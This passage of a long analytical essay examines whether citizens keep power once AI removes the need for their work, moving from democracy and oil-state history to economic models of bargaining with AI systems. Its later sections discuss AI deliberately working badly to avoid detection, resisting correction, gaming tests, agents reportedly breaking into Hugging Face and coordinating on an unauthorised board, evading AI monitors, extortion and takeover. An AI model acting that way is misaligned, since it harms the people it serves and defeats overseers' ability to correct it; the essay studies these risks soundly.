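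Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies brought in 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. The journalist Chris Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up 67 per cent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's. If wages collapsed, both governments would have to replace much of that revenue, and AI companies would be the obvious source. Each company could put about 12 per cent of tax revenue at risk by threatening to move abroad if five of them paid 60 per cent of all tax in roughly equal shares, though a government can also threaten companies, as Anthropic found.

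Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. People also do the work, so a state that treats them badly enough will run short of willing clerks, taxpayers and police officers. AI weakens both kinds of influence, even if nobody plans it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to a faster rival, which can then spend its profits on changing laws and public opinion in its favour.

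The two versions differ most over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect it to be people such as the owners of AI companies and the officials who tax them, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves. Politicians would still sign the laws, but AI would draft and interpret them, and voters and ministers might not understand the result. On this view, taking power from a few billionaires would not be enough to return it to everyone else.

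Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the usual proposal for replacing lost wages, which is for the state to tax AI and share out the money. Citizens would then rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need them for its revenue. Even if the payments were generous, the state would now have the stronger bargaining position.

### How ordinary people got the vote

In the Swing riots of 1830, farm labourers across southern England burned hayricks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Two years later Parliament gave the vote to more men, which raised the number of voters in England and Wales from about 370,000 to about 650,000. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

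In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that frightened rulers gave people votes instead of money because nobody could hold them to a promise of money once the danger had passed. The vote was a promise people could believe because it gave them a say in later decisions.

Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt only in a crisis, which comes about one year in ten. A revolt would leave each of them £12 a year better off, after counting the damage. The rich could afford to pay each of them £20 a year, but will pay only while a crisis lasts. Over ten years that begin with a crisis, a poor person can expect £20 at once and an average of £2 in each of the other nine years, or £38 in all, while a revolt would bring them £120. With the vote, the poor can tax the rich every year and get £200 each over the ten years, so they have no reason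 to revolt.

If crises came in nine years out of ten, payments alone would bring each poor person £182, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. The theory therefore predicts that people who constantly threaten revolt may get fewer political rights than people who threaten it only occasionally. There is some evidence for this odd prediction. Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger found in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018) that when Russia set up local assemblies in the 1860s, peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often.

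There is also evidence that fear of revolution influenced English voters. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831.

But fear can't explain every extension of the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when hardly anyone expected them to overthrow the government. In Britain in 1867, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives accepted a much wider vote than the Liberals had proposed the year before, partly to outmanoeuvre them, although crowds had also broken down the railings of Hyde Park in the meantime. Lizzeri and Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many existing voters wanted the change, because politicians who needed many votes had to offer things like clean water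 and sewers instead of favours to a few people.

This history gives mixed support to premise 1, that governments serve people because governments need them. Some people got the vote because they were dangerous, and others because a party hoped they would vote for it out of gratitude. Neither reason depends on how much they contributed to the treasury. The premise is easier to defend if it includes people's ability to do harm, but AI could also reduce that ability by helping governments watch and police them.

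Acemoglu and Robinson's theory also counts against a simple version of premise 3, that rights weaken once the need behind them goes. In their account, the vote was worth having only because it would outlast the threat that produced it. English farm workers, for example, still vote long after they stopped burning hayricks in large numbers. In later work, however, they allow for the rich to take the vote back in a coup, so the vote's security depends on how hard a coup would be.

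### States that live from oil

Governments that depend on oil are the nearest thing to a test of premise 3. Many historians think parliaments in England and France gained influence because kings needed taxes. Something like the reverse seems to have happened in Kuwait and Qatar, where rulers became less accountable to the merchants when oil money arrived. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that taxes had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there caused revolts, but the rebels did not ask for parliaments.

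*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It compared each state's yearly democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, with the value of its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of its economy. It allowed for income, religion, the state's earlier democracy score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. States as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than they otherwise would have.

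Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits premise 3, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly, whereas a mine or an oilfield can fund a government while employing very few people. The effect was also larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by about 0.9 points if its average income is $800, but by only about 0.2 points if its average income is $8,000.

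The need for taxes explained only part of the pattern. When Ross controlled for governments' reliance on personal and company taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent. A bigger problem is that countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in too many ways for any list of controls to cover. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times, but the effect of oil is then no longer statistically significant, according to a footnote in Ross's paper.

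The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on such comparisons. They collected data from 1800 to 2006 and tested whether a country became less democratic as its own resource income grew, after removing worldwide trends and fixed differences between countries. They also traced the individual histories of 53 resource-reliant states. They found no resource curse by either method. By their count, resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of the 53 states, and might have harmed the other eight.

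In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross think the rates diverged because foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil until governments seized the industry in the 1970s. They also object that Haber and Menaldo's 53 histories had no comparison group, which matters because an oil state can become more democratic over thirty years and still fall far behind its neighbours.

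The timing is good evidence for premise 3. Oil apparently did little to protect dictators until it brought money into the treasury. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines what happens when that money declines, using 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of this might have happened anyway, but democracy scores still rose by about 9 points out of 100 within 15 years relative to the general trend among these countries. Protests for democracy became more common, and governments did not respond with more violence. The countries were still much less democratic than those without oil.

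There has probably been a resource curse since about 1980, but mostly in the form of dictatorships lasting longer. Under premise 3, by contrast, AI would cause citizens of a democracy to lose rights they already have. Latin America is also an exception to the curse. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than the others. One likely reason is that rich people have less to fear from poor voters when oil can pay for schools and pensions. If AI made a country rich enough, the AI's owners might not mind poor people voting either.

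### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway is the best-known objection to premise 3. It found oil in the North Sea in 1969 and has remained one of the most democratic countries. Its state oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

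Drago and Laine accept the example of Norway but doubt that many countries can copy it. This may be too pessimistic for the countries where AI is likely to matter first, since several of them were democracies long before they had data centres. However, Norway still needs its citizens, who pay much of the tax and staff the hospitals and the army. It therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large income that does not come from its citizens' work, but not that it can survive without needing their work at all.

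Nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens get free schooling and health care, and usually a state job if they want one, but they have little say in how the country is run. In 2021, citizens elected most of a national council for the first time. In 2024, about nine in ten voters approved constitutional changes that abolished those elections.

Qatar's foreign workers have even less political power than its citizens, although the country could not function without them. Being needed does not help them much, because the state can send them home if they complain. The citizens' comfort must therefore have some other source, such as family ties, national feeling or the ruling family's wish to avoid trouble. Qatar is a reasonable example of how premise 4 could come true without anyone going hungry.

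Rulers with oil money differ in how much they do for their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think Oman did better because its sultan faced a serious threat of revolt and built schools and clinics to reduce it.

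*The Intelligence Curse* gives three reasons why the threat of revolt would not protect people from a government with advanced AI. The ruler would still have no economic reason to help them. Concessions made under threat can be withdrawn later. And with good enough surveillance and drones, a government might not have to fear a revolt at all. The last reason is the strongest. The second does not fit Oman well, because its main rebellion was over by 1976 and child deaths kept falling for more than thirty years afterwards. But Omanis could always have rebelled again, and when they protested in 2011, the sultan promised 50,000 new jobs.

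### Pensioners and children

Rich democracies already have millions of retired people, who do little paid work and would make poor soldiers. Their political influence is some evidence against premise 3. In July 2024, Britain's new government said it would stop paying about 10 million pensioners a winter fuel allowance of £200 to £300. The governing party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the allowance to most of them.

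The usual explanation for why pensioners keep political power after they stop working is that they have votes and working allies. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. They also pay much of the tax that funds pensions, so a government that wants their cooperation has to give some weight to what they think their parents deserve. If AI did all the work, everyone would be in a pensioner's position, but without working allies.

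Children cannot vote, but they have decades of work ahead of them, so a government that cared only about future taxes would look after them better than it looks after the retired. In 2021 the United States greatly increased its payments to families, and child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent. Congress then let the increase lapse, and in 2022 child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent, partly because other pandemic payments had also ended. Nothing similar has happened to American pensioners in recent decades. Children have working parents who vote, but this seems to protect them less than votes of their own would.

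In a working democracy, citizens' votes therefore appear to matter more than their usefulness, which counts against premises 1 and 3. If everyone lived on state payments, voters would agree about those payments more than they do now, and no party could hope to win by cutting them. But a government that lost an election might stay in office if obedient machines had replaced its soldiers and officials.

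### Slow adoption

Other objections concern premise 2, that AI will remove the need for people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. Even if AI could design a new medicine in a week, patients would still have to take it for months or years before anyone knew whether it was safe. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI systems write research papers on their own, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

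Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues that many fields adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. Government has many such fields. If a tax office wrongly fines a million people, an apology and a software update are not enough to put it right. *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), goes further and argues that even human-level AI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without humans.

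If Farrell and Shalizi are right, premise 2 is false and the argument fails. If adoption is merely slow, the argument still holds but the danger comes later. A long delay would help citizens greatly by giving them time to secure their position while governments still need them. But policing may need fewer people well before other government work does, and a ruler who cares little about wrongful arrests will not wait decades to make sure the software is safe.

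Kapoor and colleagues call institutions such as courts and parliaments an important source of stability, but say they need serious reform to keep providing it.

### Whether institutions can outlast the need for people

Much of the power that people hold today depends little on what they could do by themselves. An 85-year-old shareholder in an electricity company could not personally stop the staff from keeping her dividend, yet she receives it because officials and judges expect one another to uphold her claim. A voter's claim on the government works in the same way. The view that votes will become worthless once voters have nothing to withhold is therefore incomplete without a reason why shares will not. AI could even strengthen such claims, because a machine that reliably follows the law leaves officials less room to ignore it.

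This is a serious objection to premise 3, but owners do have an advantage over voters. If a company's machines both run and guard its factories, its managers can withhold something from the government, which a voter without such machines can't do. But the managers could also ignore their small shareholders, so most shareholders have the same interest as voters in keeping the courts strong.

Drago and Laine agree that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia, but think incentives outweigh it in the long run. They give examples from the historian Ian Morris and others. Nearly all farming societies became hierarchical, whatever their members might have preferred. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured small groups of chariot-riding warriors, and power spread out again when iron, which was more common, made it possible to arm whole infantries. States that resisted such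 changes tended to lose to states that did not. If an AI-run state that neglects its people can out-compete one that looks after them, the second state may have to neglect its people too or be conquered.

The examples mostly unfolded over centuries, so they are weak evidence of how citizens will fare in the next fifty years. Competitive pressure may also be weaker in a rich world. Suppose a country produces 100 and spends 20 of it on its citizens. If AI raises output to 1,000 and the country doubles its spending on citizens to 40, that spending falls from 20 to 4 per cent of output. A ruthless rival would gain only that 4 per cent by letting its people starve. The gain would be larger if people needed land and energy that AI could use far more profitably, a danger Kulveit and colleagues take seriously, or if citizens insisted on a fixed share of output.

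Rulers have values as well as incentives. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 while it was still profitable, although the enslaved people could offer Parliament nothing in return. Campaigners had persuaded enough voters and members of Parliament that the trade was wrong. Drago and Laine therefore go too far when they write that powerful actors "don't care about you out of the goodness of their heart". Premise 1 leaves out values, and they could survive automation. But British slave traders had been at work for more than two centuries by 1807, and people who depend entirely on someone else's conscience may wait a long time for help. Kulveit and colleagues add that values can change, especially if people come to get most of their news, advice and company from AI.

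Even if citizens keep all their rights, those rights may come to matter less. Rose Hadshar, who has researched AI-enabled coups, told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that she did not expect countries like the United States to take away the vote. She described a future in which small groups within each party choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that run them. In that future, nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers voters the largest payments wins. Most people are getting richer, so they have little reason to object. A few very powerful people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

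It is hard to say when such a country would stop being a democracy. Its voters could still remove a government that cut their payments, which Qataris cannot do. They might also use AI to organise, which Hadshar thinks could make majorities quicker and more effective than ever before. But they would have trouble using their votes on a question that no candidate had raised, and they could no longer strike to make politicians address it.

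## Bargaining between humans and AI systems

If power passes to the AI systems themselves, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people will have to get good terms from systems whose goals may be quite different from their own.

### When an AI system is a party

An AI system becomes a separate party in bargaining when it pursues a goal that its controllers do not share and can make them worse off by doing so. If a landlord's software raises a tenant's rent by £50, the tenant has to bargain with the landlord, who can change the setting. But suppose the landlord's AI spends some of the rent on computing for its own project, and works badly whenever the landlord stops the spending. The landlord must then either get rid of the AI or reach an agreement with it.

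Mohseni defines an AI's preferences by what it reliably does, which leaves open whether it has an inner life. If AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the people who control the AI, and the outcome depends on how much they care about everyone else.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites the attack as an example of the harm that one firm's AI agents can do to others. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in after communicating on an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test was scored. That was not OpenAI's goal, but OpenAI owned the computers they ran on, so it did not need to offer them anything.

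It is also unclear whether 700 agents count as one party or 700. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two ways of identifying an AI. "Thin" identity links an AI's actions to a responsible human, and "thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals. Thin identity is enough for suing a careless owner, but bargaining with the AI requires thick identity, because an AI's promise is worth little if the copy that made it can vanish, or if the penalty for breaking it falls on a different copy with other goals.

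Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the corporation's money. Corporations that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of computing power and close. This might produce agents consistent enough to bargain with, though many human companies survive for decades with managers who pursue conflicting goals.

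### What each side can withhold

| | Who holds it | How the other side could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Humans | Get it from another owner, or steal it |
| Legal rights | Humans | Act through a person or company that has them |
| Physical work, such as building chip factories and repairing power lines | Humans | Use robots |
| Labour | AI systems | Use another model, retrain this one, or hire people |
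| Knowledge | AI systems | Use another model, or do the research without AI |

Humans have the stronger position for now, because an AI cannot run without compute and its owner can cut off the supply at any time. An AI can withhold only the knowledge it has not yet handed over. If it openly refuses to work, its owner may replace it. Deliberately working badly might serve it better, because this is harder to detect.

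A few companies and governments own most of the compute, so they, rather than humanity as a whole, hold the bargaining power that comes from controlling it. An AI that cannot get computing time from one company may be able to buy it from a competitor.

### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni's model has humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The terms depend largely on three quantities:

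- The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. It runs from 0, where the AI can do nothing alone, to 1, where it needs nobody.
- The cost humans can impose is what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- The AI's alignment is the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1. The rest of the weight goes to its own goal.

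Human welfare in the model is

1 − e^(−productivity × human share of resources).

Before AI, humans had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes the resources humans hold four times as productive, a quarter of the resources gives them the same welfare as before, because 4 × ¼ = 1. They gain from AI only if they keep more than a quarter.

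Start with an AI that has no alignment and faces no cost from conflict. If its independence is 0.6, it can produce 60 per cent of its maximum by taking everything and working alone. With human help it is fully productive, so it could give up as much as 40 per cent of the resources and still do no worse. Humans need only 25 per cent, so both sides can gain. If its independence is 0.8, it will give up at most 20 per cent, which is too little. Exchange can therefore keep humans above their old position only while independence is below 3/4. (This also assumes that keeping the human workforce going takes no more than a quarter of the resources.)

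This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without human help, so the help is worth the same fraction of its output.

Below the limit, a good deal for humans is possible but not assured. Suppose the AI can do nothing without people, but humans would lose half of their old welfare if talks failed, and keeping them fit for work takes 5 per cent of the resources. An AI with all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait far longer, would offer humans just under 10 per cent. That would leave them with half of what they had before AI, despite the AI's dependence on them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides was possible without alignment in 62 per cent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the range of values tested,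 so they are not probabilities.

Humans can also keep resources if they are able to do damage. If a fully independent AI has no alignment, humans can keep their quarter of the resources only if the AI would lose more than a quarter of its maximum output in a conflict. Suppose humans can always destroy 3 units of output. That is 30 per cent of what an AI with a capability of 10 can produce, but only 3 per cent for an AI with a capability of 100, so the threat has to grow with the AI's capability. An AI that shares resources only because of a threat would do better if humans did not exist, which gives it a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

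### How much alignment humans would need

Once an AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear, everything it leaves to humans reduces what it can spend on its own goal. At a capability of 10, a quarter of the resources would have given it 2.5 units of output. In human hands the same quarter produces 0.63 units of welfare. The AI is better off leaving humans that much than leaving them nothing only if

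alignment × 0.63 > (1 − alignment) × 2.5,

which requires an alignment of about 0.80. At a capability of 100, the quarter is worth 25 units to the AI, and the minimum rises to about 0.98.

These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will choose the split it likes best, and the alignment required rises to 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.99 at 100. Each extra share of resources benefits humans less than the one before, so an AI might willingly give them a tenth but stop well before a quarter.

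A figure such as 0.80 means little in itself, because it depends on the units for human welfare and for the AI's output. The trend as AI systems become more capable is more informative. The required alignment approaches 1 if the value these systems get from each extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to what humans get from it. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. For example, an AI trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could always use another data centre, but an AI that keeps a museum at 20 degrees would not always have a use for one.

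If the premise is false, a moderately aligned AI may be enough. Suppose human productivity rises with capability, from 4 to 40 as capability goes from 10 to 100. Humans then need only a fortieth of the resources, so the AI again loses 2.5 units and the minimum alignment needed stays at 0.80. Mohseni also ran the 16,384 cases with goals whose value does not grow with capability. Among cases where the AI was strong and nearly independent and humans would lose a great deal in a conflict, the median alignment needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

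The premise is open to doubt. More resources would help with almost any open-ended goal, but their value need not keep rising without limit, and an AI might well have many modest aims that are soon satisfied. On the other hand, people will always need some land, food and energy, however productive they become. The claim that humans will need nearly perfect alignment is therefore much less certain than the claim that exchange stops protecting them once AI can do without them.

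People may also want to keep the ability to correct an AI, and an AI that cares about its goal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose this ability accounts for three-tenths of human welfare, and no amount of comfort can compensate for losing it completely. If the AI has all the bargaining power and full human control means a 50 per cent chance of correction, the AI will accept that control only if its alignment is at least 0.63. If better oversight raises the chance to 90 per cent, the minimum rises to 0.75. This result holds even if the AI's goals can be satisfied.

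An AI may also learn to care about something that only partly tracks human welfare, such as customer ratings. If its alignment appears to be 0.9 but only half of its apparent concern for people tracks their actual welfare, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.82.

### Competition among AI systems

Several AI systems might compete for human help. In Mohseni's model, they bid until the winner gains nothing from winning. If their independence is 0.5, humans could get half of the resources, even if each system could drive a very hard bargain on its own. If their independence is 0.9, humans get at most a tenth, which is less than they need. Competition can get people the full value of their help but can't raise that value. Copies of one model, or several models from one developer, may bargain as a single party rather than compete.

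Competition can make AI systems less generous too. Suppose an aligned AI leaves humans a quarter of its resources, while a misaligned one keeps everything and so grows faster. Misaligned systems will spread unless penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors confiscate half the resources of each misaligned system they catch, and catch 60 per cent of them, the average loss is 30 per cent and aligned systems win. With a catch rate of only 40 per cent, the loss falls to 20 per cent and misaligned systems take over.

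Using AI systems as monitors adds a further danger. Suppose the monitors catch 90 per cent of misaligned systems when nearly all monitors are aligned, but catch fewer as misaligned systems spread among them. If the penalty is still half, misaligned systems die out when they make up less than 44 per cent of the population and take over when they make up more.

So far, developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, and AI systems do not multiply simply by accumulating resources. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a model as a penalty, so the result is less alarming than it first sounds. It implies that someone has to keep removing misaligned systems, and do it well enough.

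One generous AI would not be enough to maintain the human share. If several AI systems care about people, each would prefer that another support them. Those that give also grow more slowly than those that don't. In the model, if even one AI cares too little, it will eventually hold so much of the total that the human share falls to a quarter or less.

Humans will not all do equally well either. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of people control what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, they stay better off than before until the AI's independence passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent need an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when its independence is only 0.5. But Mohseni assumed that they were weaker bargainers with more to lose. Without that assumption, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

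### Why a selfish superintelligence might spare people

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI will buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, and gives three reasons why it might still not take everything.

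People may be able to move to a rival AI's territory. Suppose the local AI can seize zinc worth 100 this year, but so many miners then leave that it gets only 20 a year afterwards. If it takes 60 a year instead, the miners stay. It gives up 40 this year and gains 40 in every later year. It should therefore take the 60 as long as it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

Even if nobody can leave, a ruler that expects to last has a reason to take less, because miners who lose everything have no reason to dig. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human autocrats, and it also explains why the gang that stayed near the farm took only part of the harvest.

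The third case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. Miners can respond by producing only what they need themselves, since nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's work on nineteenth-century Central Africa, where villagers who stored few goods gave armed traders a reason to offer them credit instead of robbing them. If zinc today is worth 10 to the AI and leaving the miners alone is worth 8, the AI will pay as long as waiting reduces the value of the zinc by no more than a fifth, and will otherwise leave the miners alone.

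Only the third case lets people gain from dealing with the AI. In the other two, they hand over part of their output every year and get nothing for it, so they are worse off than if the AI did not exist. Thompson claims only that they would escape the worst outcome. The third case also assumes that the AI cannot force people to work. If it could, Thompson expects it to give them food, medical care and education wherever this raised their output, as a calculating slave-owner might.

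All three arguments depend on the AI being patient. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future could make them more predatory. But an AI that expects its developer to retire it next year has little reason to protect next year's zinc supply. Patience can also give an AI a reason to replace people. Suppose the AI takes 60 a year from human miners, and robots that cost 600 could get 120 a year from the same mines. The extra 60 a year would take ten years to cover the cost of the robots, so only a patient AI would replace the miners.

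More importantly, the AI must want what people produce. If it can get zinc more cheaply without human miners, they can't put pressure on it by moving to a rival, stopping work or producing only what they need, because it loses nothing it values. If it wants the land under their houses instead, it can take the land once without losing any later output it wants. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep human output useful, but as with wages, that output may be worth less to the AI than the resources people use.

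Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI might harm people as a side effect, for example by polluting, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI could already make what it needed and Thompson assumes that no government could stop it from taking anything else.

Pinter describes a gentler discipline inside ordinary firms, with a similar limit. Suppose a software company's AI spends some of its computing on passing tests without doing the work the tests are meant to measure. If AI systems at many firms do this, the firms need fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each hour of useful AI work more profitable, so an AI whose goals include profit shifts back toward that work. But if the cheating also makes a general disaster more likely, expected profits fall while test scores keep their value, so the AI may cheat more.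 An AI whose only goal was high scores would ignore profit.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to make peace worth more to AI systems by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Companies already have these rights. AI systems are currently property, so an owner may delete or retrain one that has other goals, and keep anything it earns. Such an AI has a reason to resist, and people who foresee this have a reason to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs, where attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it:

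| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A peace treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be shut down would not help either, because humans could withdraw it later and the AI would know this.

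Courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time. If each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has little reason to fear a fine, but trade would give AI systems something to lose, so fines could deter them.

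This makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000, than by trading, which gets it nothing. Suppose each side must choose now between attacking and trading from then on. If they expect only 1,667 deals, trading is better only if the other side is about 99.9 per cent likely to trade too. The threshold falls to 50 per cent with 2,000 deals and to 9 per cent with 5,000. The proposal therefore works best when both sides expect many deals.

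Trade gives an AI a reason not to attack humans only if it expects to profit from future deals. As it needs people less, those deals become less valuable, and an attack may also become safer. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, since much stronger systems "may simply not need anything from humans", but they expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile for longer than many people think. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade fall to zero as the AI stops depending on humans, and that its rights then give it no reason to keep the peace.

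Property rights could even speed this up. An AI that earns computing time and spends it well will eventually own computers, and humans will then be unable to withhold computing time from it, which is the main thing they can withhold now. It could also legally outbid people for land and energy. An algorithmic corporation with human owners would carry less of this risk than an AI that owned itself, provided the owners could still replace its managers.

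Limited contract rights seem worth trying while AI systems depend heavily on people. An AI that can openly earn computing time has less reason to steal it. The rights could at first cover only small sums, and a cap on how much compute an AI may own would protect some of humans' bargaining power. But these rights help keep the peace while humans and AI systems need each other, and can't keep it on their own once that need has gone.

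### Whether an AI that does not need people would harm them

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports giving AI systems rights and adds that people would lose little by doing so if the systems were aligned, since the systems could give their earnings to people. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes compared this to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. He argued that an AI that wants more than the law allows will look for a way to get it, wherever the law sets the limit. Barnett replied that most people with different goals manage to live together because they seldom gain from crime, and that good laws could make this true of most AI systems.

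Byrnes doubted that human experience is a good guide to how AI systems would behave. Most people never seriously consider murdering a business partner, whatever the chance of getting away with it, because they care what others think of them. An AI without that motive might weigh the odds each time. Laws also depend on police officers and judges who mostly do not take bribes, and a society of purely self-interested AI systems would have trouble finding such officials.

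Barnett has a different answer for the long run, when AI systems may no longer need people. Harming humans would become easier, but AI systems would also gain less from it. Hardly anyone has a reason to attack hunter-gatherers today, because they almost never get in anyone's way. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a strong reason to fight them.

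This is a good reply to the fear that AI would attack people as rivals, but a weaker one to the fear that it would want their land. About 4,000 Selk'nam hunter-gatherers lived in Tierra del Fuego when sheep ranchers arrived in the 1880s. The Selk'nam threatened no government, but the ranchers wanted their hunting grounds, and some ranchers paid a bounty for each person killed. By 1930, killings and disease had left only about a hundred. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have fared much better. India forbids outsiders to go near them, and their small island has little that anyone wants badly.

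Mohseni agrees with Barnett about an AI that can get all it wants without touching what humans have. They disagree about how likely such an AI is, which again depends largely on whether AI goals are insatiable.

Barnett also considers whether people might end up like wild animals, which humans often kill unintentionally when they clear a forest, and gives three reasons to expect better. People, unlike animals, can negotiate and sign agreements. They may also be able to keep up by upgrading themselves with new technology. Finally, today's AI systems may want a rule that protects less capable minds, because newer systems will one day overtake them too.

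The first reason helps only if people still have something to offer or can rely on someone to enforce the agreement, and the second may come too late for many. The third is more promising, because it gives even a selfish AI a reason to protect the weak. But an AI that thought it could upgrade itself would have less use for such a rule, and the rule might cover outdated AI systems without covering humans.

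Byrnes pointed out that the strong can also use negotiation for extortion. An AI could offer not to start a pandemic in return for a large payment, and people would be right to accept. As the AI grew stronger, the terms would get worse. Barnett accepted that this could happen but did not think it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, since AI would create so much new wealth. He expected people could still have a comfortable retirement.

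Growth could leave people better off, because a small share of a much larger total can be worth more than everything they had before. But Ben ended up with less than he would have had alone, although he and Ada produced more together. Keeping people comfortable takes a smaller share of a larger total, but that doesn't give an AI a reason to do it if it neither needs people nor cares about them.

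## Securing terms before bargaining power shifts

People could try to settle the terms now, while AI systems and their owners still need them. But a party may break its promises once it no longer needs the other side. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and have used it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

### Why a rising party's promises fail

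Suppose Ada and Ben have £100 to divide in each of two years. Either can start a fight, which destroys a fifth of whatever is left to divide and gives the winner the rest. Ben would win nine times in ten this year. By next year Ada will have grown strong enough that he would win only one time in ten.

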